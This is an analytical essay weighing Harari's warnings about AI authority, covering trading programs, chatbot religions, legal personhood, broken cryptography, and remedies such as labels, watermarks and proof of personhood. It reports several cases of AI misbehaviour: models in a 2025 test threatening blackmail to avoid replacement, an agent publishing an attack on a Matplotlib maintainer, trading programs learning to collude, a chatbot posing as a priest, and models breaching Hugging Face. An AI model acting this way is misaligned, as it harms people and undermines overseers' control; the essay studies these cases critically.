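Finance has relied on automated decisions for much longer. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading drove much of the fall. Nobody fully understood the crash while it was happening, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. But people still had the power to respond. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, and regulators introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast.

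Programs that learn their own strategies may be harder to supervise. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs learned to compete less with one another, which raised their profits, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In a real market, a bank that can't express its program's strategy in human terms can't be sure that the strategy serves the bank's aims, even if it hires more people to review trades.

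AI agents have also started to make payments. In September 2025 Google announced a protocol under which a user signs a digital mandate that limits what an agent may buy. For example, someone might authorise an agent to buy a concert ticket for under $100 as soon as sales open. The agent chooses the moment and perhaps the seller, but the user's mandate gives it the power to spend. Harari's forecast goes much further, to AI-made financial devices that no human can understand, but there is still no public example of one.

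### Machine-written scripture

Harari argued in Davos that religions of the book are especially exposed to AI. He said that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and AI can remember every Jewish book, which no human can. But in a famous story in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, a rabbi supports his legal opinion with miracles, and a voice from heaven declares him right. The other rabbis overrule the voice because the Torah "is not in heaven" and the majority decides. The story suggests that Judaism need not defer to a program just because it can recall more texts. Mind Matters (2026) makes a similar Christian argument, that AI can repeat what interpreters have said but has not spent a life in prayer.

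Believers may not follow their own doctrines, so their reactions to machines also matter. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied robot preachers in 2023 at a Buddhist temple in Japan and a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to hear a robot or a human. People found the robots and the temples that used them less credible, and showed less religious commitment after the robots' sermons. A chatbot that answers personal questions could do better than a robot with a prepared sermon. When a Catholic chapel in Lucerne let visitors talk to an AI Jesus in 2024, about two-thirds of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience, though these visitors had chosen to try it.

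Religious organisations can also take away a machine's authority. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched Father Justin, a chatbot presented as a priest. Users reported that it claimed to be a real priest and offered them absolution. Within days the group relaunched it as a layman.

These chatbots interpret scriptures that people already accept, whereas Harari's 2023 essay predicted cults around texts that no human wrote. A closer match appeared in 2025, when some users began sharing mystical texts about spirals and awakening that their chatbots had written. Adele Lopez, who collected many of these posts, found that users also exchanged prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Some users treated the texts as revelations. Nobody appears to have planned this, but people did much of the work of selecting and spreading the texts. The number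 of sincere believers is unknown.

The best-known machine religion is much weaker evidence. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Within days it had a mock religion called Crustafarianism, with prophets, scriptures and the tenet that memory is sacred. One user said his agent had founded it while he slept. But owners could set their agents' personalities and tell them what to post. The security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 owners, and that nothing stopped people from posting as agents themselves.

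In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people had intervened. The software behind most of the agents activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting them. Li traced six of the network's viral episodes and found none that had clearly started with an agent acting by itself. There is also no sign that people worship according to Crustafarian scripture, so the scripture doesn't fulfil Harari's prediction even if agents wrote all of it.

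### Should AI be a legal person?

At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person can own property, sue and be sued, and need not have a mind or a body. Companies, a river in New Zealand and some Hindu gods in India are all legal persons, but human executives or trustees make their decisions. Harari argues that AI is different because it could make its own decisions. In the August 2026 interview with The Economist, he called for an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI.

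At least three American states bar AI from legal personhood: Idaho since 2022, North Dakota since 2023 and Utah since 2024. Their laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural world, and seem to be as much a response to campaigns for the rights of nature as to fear of AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 focused more directly on AI, and would also have prevented AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

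Such laws stop an AI from holding rights in its own name, but they don't stop a company from doing whatever its AI recommends. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law might let software control a company that has no human members. Harari's worry that AI could hold real authority therefore remains even where the law bans AI personhood.

Personhood could also protect the businesses that use AI. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

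### Signatures and trust

Authority often depends on proof that the right person approved a text, and for digital documents the proof is usually a cryptographic signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Three days earlier, US agencies had said that recent AI advances do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

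Neither company has said that anyone can now forge signatures. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures*, which promotes a company selling replacements, points out that if forgery became possible, people could also dispute genuine wills, mortgages and land titles signed the old way. This resembles Dennett's argument about counterfeit people, since a few fakes can make everyone doubt the real thing. Courts could still use witnesses, bank records and paper copies, but that would be slower. Forging signatures is the most literal way AI could "hack" institutions, though here people directed the testing and warned the government.

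### A tool or an agent?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, objects that describing AI as an independent agent hides the companies responsible for it. Diella is a good example, because headlines about an AI minister drew attention away from the officials who ran it. Harari's speech partly supports her, since he compared AIs to immigrants and said they would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in the United States or China. If so, the AI would be working as intended, and the danger would come from that corporation or government.

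In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People can control a system without understanding everything inside it, because they can limit its access, audit its results and build in ways to stop it, such as the trading pauses introduced after the flash crash. The Department of Transportation's plan fits their argument less well, because they rely partly on regulation to slow down risky uses, and in this case the regulator itself was in a hurry.

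Harari replies that a system that can make decisions and invent things is more than a tool. He said in Davos that AI, unlike a knife, can choose whether to cut salad or commit murder. In an earlier interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he imagined a coffee machine that invents a new drink and makes a cup without being asked, so nobody could predict what it would do next.

Harari is right that AI systems can invent things and take many steps without instructions for each one, but this doesn't settle who is responsible for what they do. A dog also makes its own decisions, but its owner still has to pay if the dog bites someone. Bender's point about responsibility can be correct even if Harari is right about what AI can do.

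### Has AI influenced a society for its own ends?

Another of Harari's comparisons depends on AI having aims of its own. In Davos, he told the partly legendary story of Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They defeated his enemies and then took his country. Harari said that AI agents have shown they can acquire a will to survive and have learned to lie.

Most of the evidence for this comes from tests. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. When the models learned that they might be replaced, many threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and the models may have learned this behavior from human stories about blackmail. The experiment can't show that the models had "a will to survive," but they did try to manipulate someone without being asked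 to.

Something similar has happened outside a test. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice against AI. Its anonymous owner later said that he had not ordered the attack, although he had instructed the agent to stand its ground. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The agent's aim came partly from its owner's instructions, so this is not a clear example of AI-directed influence. It also affected only one man's reputation, for a few weeks.

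AI systems have also caused harm without trying to influence anyone. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That was a serious loss of control, but breaching a company's computers doesn't change what a society believes.

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of AI-directed influence on a society. The large effects on record are either directed by people, as with Chinese censorship and the changes to Grok, or undirected, as with the spread of "delve". AI-directed influence could be hard to recognise, because a slanted answer looks the same whatever caused it. Researchers could look for it by asking a model hundreds of matched questions about restricting AI and restricting other risky technologies, such as new drugs. If the model consistently argued against limits on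 AI but not on the other technologies, they would then have to rule out its instructions, its training data and its maker's commercial interests as causes before concluding that the aim was its own.

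## Whether disclosure, labels and proof of personhood would help

The first rule Harari proposed in his 2023 essay was that AI must disclose that it is AI. This rule directly addresses his prediction that bots will pass as people. It would help less with chatbots that users already know are machines, such as companion apps.

| Remedy | What it could weaken | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| An "AI-generated" label | Fake people and faked images | Chatbots that users know are machines |
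| Disclosure of a chatbot's aim | Persuasion by campaigns and advertisers | Slant that nobody intended |
| A general warning about AI | Persuasion by chatbots, including the useful kind | Fake accounts |
| Watermarks and signed records | Machine-made work that passes as human | False statements by people |
| Proof of personhood | Networks of fake accounts | Real people who post what AI writes |
| Payment and platform rules | Displacement of human creators | What people ask chatbots in private |

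### Labels on messages and images

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

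The label did tell people something new, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message. But the word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and few people hold firm views on the policies involved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), however, describes another experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a label also weakened health messages, although strong arguments partly made up for it.

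Labels do more against faked images than against written arguments. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated pictures. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. A picture persuades people because it looks like evidence that something happened, and the label undermines that evidence, whereas the quality of an argument about college sport doesn't depend on who wrote it.

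But the "AI-generated" label hardly changed people's stated willingness to share the pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues also cite research in which AI labels made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story.

The best use of a label may be to stop machines from being counted as people, but none of these experiments tests that. If the twelve fake neighbours in the wind farm example carried labels, readers could leave them out of the count even if they found the arguments convincing. But whoever runs fake neighbours has a strong reason not to label them.

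### Warnings about a chatbot's aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for the policy in the same way for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what participants saw on the screen:

- With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
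- With a prominent "AI-generated" label, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the label and the chatbot's instructions, it rose by 6.3 points. The instructions included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

The label failed because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

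A much vaguer warning may also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by an estimated 48% overall and 46% for the general warning alone. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce overall trust in AI.

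"About half" may overstate the benefit of warnings. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the change by about 2 points, which is closer to a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. This ratio is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but it makes the size of the benefit less certain than whether warnings help at all.

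A speaker's aim should matter more to a listener than whether the speaker is a human or a machine. Suppose a woman thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. A neutral adviser would make a strong case for it 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad, so a strong case should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%. A hired advocate might make a strong case 95% of the time for a good policy and 85% of the time for a bad one, so the same case from the advocate should raise her confidence only to about 53%. Learning that the adviser is a machine should not change these numbers unless she suspects machines of being advocates.

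The "Overt" version of the conspiracy experiment seems to contradict this. When Costello and colleagues told believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. But the Overt group had only 132 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points, so a loss of a quarter of the effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

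The warnings also differed. The Overt group learned that the AI had a goal, but the other two studies also gave people a reason to think that it might hide something. The subject may matter too. Both sides of a dispute about housing can usually find decent arguments, so a decent case for one side is weak evidence that it is right, but an honest advocate would struggle to find equally good evidence for most conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Testing the same warning in both kinds of conversation would help to settle whether the subject matters.

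Disclosure of intent relies on a campaign to describe itself honestly. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure also made people view the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favour stronger penalties, so a campaign would have a motive to keep the description vague. A school or a chatbot company can give a general warning without the campaign's cooperation, but people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Warnings could also weaken persuasion that helps people, such as a health service's chatbot correcting a false belief about vaccines.

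Disclosing an AI's instructions would not help against influence that nobody directed. For example, nobody had asked for the slant in GPT-4o's historical summaries, so there was no hidden aim to reveal.

### Watermarks and signed records

Labelling machine-made content requires a way to identify it. Watermarks come closest to the technical mark that Dennett hoped for. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each step. The program then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

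In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should be green. The chance of 130 or more being green by luck is less than one in 50,000. In a 20-word post, the same proportion (13 or more green words) would occur by luck about 13% of the time. Watermarks therefore work better for articles than for the short comments that fake neighbours post.

Rewording or translating AI-generated text can remove its watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Someone who works out the watermark's pattern can also add it to human writing to discredit the author. Watermarks in images and sound have similar problems.

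Signed provenance records let honest sources show where a file came from. A camera or editing program records how it made the file, calculates a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the fingerprint, which will not match if someone has changed the file without recording the change. Many camera, software and media companies support a common standard for these records, C2PA.

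Screenshots usually remove a picture's provenance record, and many uploads do too, so a missing record proves little. A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, since a photographer can stage a scene or photograph a screen. Checking a record also depends on secure signatures, which is one reason to replace weak cryptography promptly. Records that include names, times and places can endanger someone who photographs police violence. If editors come to distrust files without records, people with old phones will have more trouble getting their pictures believed.

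### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood credential shows that a real person runs an account without revealing who that person is. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the general design in a paper on "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The applicant stores the credential on a phone. When she joins a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site also receives a code that is the same every time she uses that site but different on every other site. The site can use the code to refuse her a second account, but neither the site nor the issuer can track her across the web.

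Personhood credentials limit how many accounts someone can run, but not what people post from them. A holder can paste in a chatbot's comments or rent the credential out. If renting one costs $20, the twelve fake neighbours would cost $240, which a wind farm's opponents could easily afford. The 6,000 personas needed for the same swing among 10,000 commenters would cost $120,000 and require thousands of people to keep quiet. Credentials would therefore protect national debates better than small towns, where undetected manipulation is most plausible.

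The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official identification, so a credential based on passports would exclude many people. Iris scans avoid that problem but can draw objections from regulators. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues credentials after scanning people's eyes, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. A single issuer could also deny credentials to a government's critics. Having several issuers reduces this danger, but unless they can check for duplicates together, one person could get a credential from each of five issuers and open five accounts.

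### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest version of Harari's rule. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 50*), companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest.

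These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A European Union amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, and that deadline has also passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that it generally calls for several layers of marking.

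The Act has wide exceptions. AI-generated text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so readers can't assume that an unlabelled article is human work. The Act doesn't cover people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity. Article 50 also doesn't require a chatbot's operator to disclose an intention to persuade. A separate EU law makes political advertisers name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to chatbots, which that law doesn't now cover.

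China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The rules forbid people from maliciously removing or forging labels. However, a provider may give a user content without a visible label on request, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps records for at least six months. Those records could help investigators trace fraud, and could also help the state identify satirists.

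A narrow version of Harari's rule took effect in California in 2019, four years before his essay. It bans bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote. The state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to say clearly that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

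The reminder to take a break may do more good than the reminder that the companion is artificial, because people who grieved for GPT-4o already knew that it was a program. The law does not specifically ban the emotional farewells that companion apps use to delay users who want to leave.

### An index of human influence

Labels do even less to prevent cultural displacement, because people can knowingly choose AI-generated songs and AI friends. Sahoo proposes that governments track displacement with an index of human influence on culture, made up of four scores between 0 and 1. The example values below are invented.

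| Part | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI's share of attention, averaged across fields such as music and books | 0.80 |
| Selection | The share of decisions about what people see that a person meaningfully oversees | 0.30 |
| Participation | The share of social interaction time that people spend with other people and not with AI | 0.95 |
| Diversity | The variety of machine-made works relative to human ones, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.50 |

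For diversity, Sahoo uses Shannon entropy, which rises as works spread more evenly over more categories. If human works are spread evenly over four languages, their entropy is 2 bits. If machine-made works are spread evenly over two, theirs is 1 bit, which gives the score of 0.50. The index is then a weighted sum:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the example country scores 0.64. If production and participation count for 40% each and the other two for 10% each, it scores 0.78. With those weights reversed, it scores about 0.50. The country's culture is the same in each case, so a government that wants a better score could argue for different weights.

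A single total can also hide a loss. If participation fell from 0.95 to 0.75 while diversity rose from 0.50 to 0.70, the equally weighted index would stay the same, although people were spending much more of their social time with machines. Sahoo partly avoids this by requiring a review when any part falls by more than a set amount within a year. But with a limit of five points, a part could lose four points a year for ten years without triggering a review. The proposal also includes fixed warning levels, which would catch such a decline and seem better suited to a loss that is expected to be gradual.

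Some parts are much easier to measure than others. By Deezer's figures, genuine listening to AI music is so rare that music would score above 0.99 for production. Selection would probably have scored low years before ChatGPT, because recommendation systems already filled most social media feeds. Sahoo suggests measuring participation with surveys and device logs. Even with privacy protections, this would mean monitoring how much time people spend with their friends.

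### Payment and platform rules

Sahoo would also require AI companies to share licensing revenue with human creators. European countries have long had similar levies on copying equipment, which compensate authors and musicians for private copies. Payment could keep some people in creative work, but it wouldn't bring them an audience. The amounts might also be small. A fund of $1 billion shared equally among 10 million creators would pay each $100. Dividing it by popularity would give more to those who need it least, and dividing it by contribution would be difficult because there is no agreed way to measure how much one song contributed to a model's output.

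Platforms can affect what gets attention more directly. Deezer, for example, tags AI tracks and excludes them from recommendations. Such rules depend on accurate detection, and musicians need a way to appeal mistakes. Even at the low error rate Deezer reports, its detector could wrongly flag up to nine human tracks a day, or more than 3,000 a year. Platforms must also decide how to treat mixed work, such as a poet's lyrics set to machine-made music.

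### Free expression and who decides

Labeling rules can restrict speech unrelated to fraud. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The disclaimer the law required would have filled his screen. The EU's rule is less restrictive because it lets satirists and artists disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

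Proof of personhood raises a different worry, because many people have good reasons to write anonymously. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the *Federalist Papers* in support of the American Constitution under a shared pen name, "Publius". A well-designed credential would still allow pen names. Three people could also write as one author on one site and as several on another, unless a site enforced a rule against it. Users would have to trust both the site's policy and the issuer's mathematics.

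Sahoo's proposal goes furthest. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, would set the weights in the index and issue binding rules. Makers of new kinds of cultural AI would have to show that their systems were culturally safe and get permission before releasing them. Sahoo offers a proof that a new kind of application causes no disempowerment while it awaits review. This is true because nobody can use it yet, which also means that it brings no benefits.

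Each cultural community would have assembly seats in proportion to its "cultural stake" instead of its share of the vote. That could protect a small language group that always loses elections, but somebody would first have to decide which groups count as communities and how large their stakes are. Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that official statements of a community's values could entrench identities that its members dispute. England required printers to get books licensed until 1695, and the licensers could suppress heresy and political dissent along with anything harmful. An assembly with power over new AI tools for writing or music would need strict limits on its grounds for refusal and a court that could overrule it.
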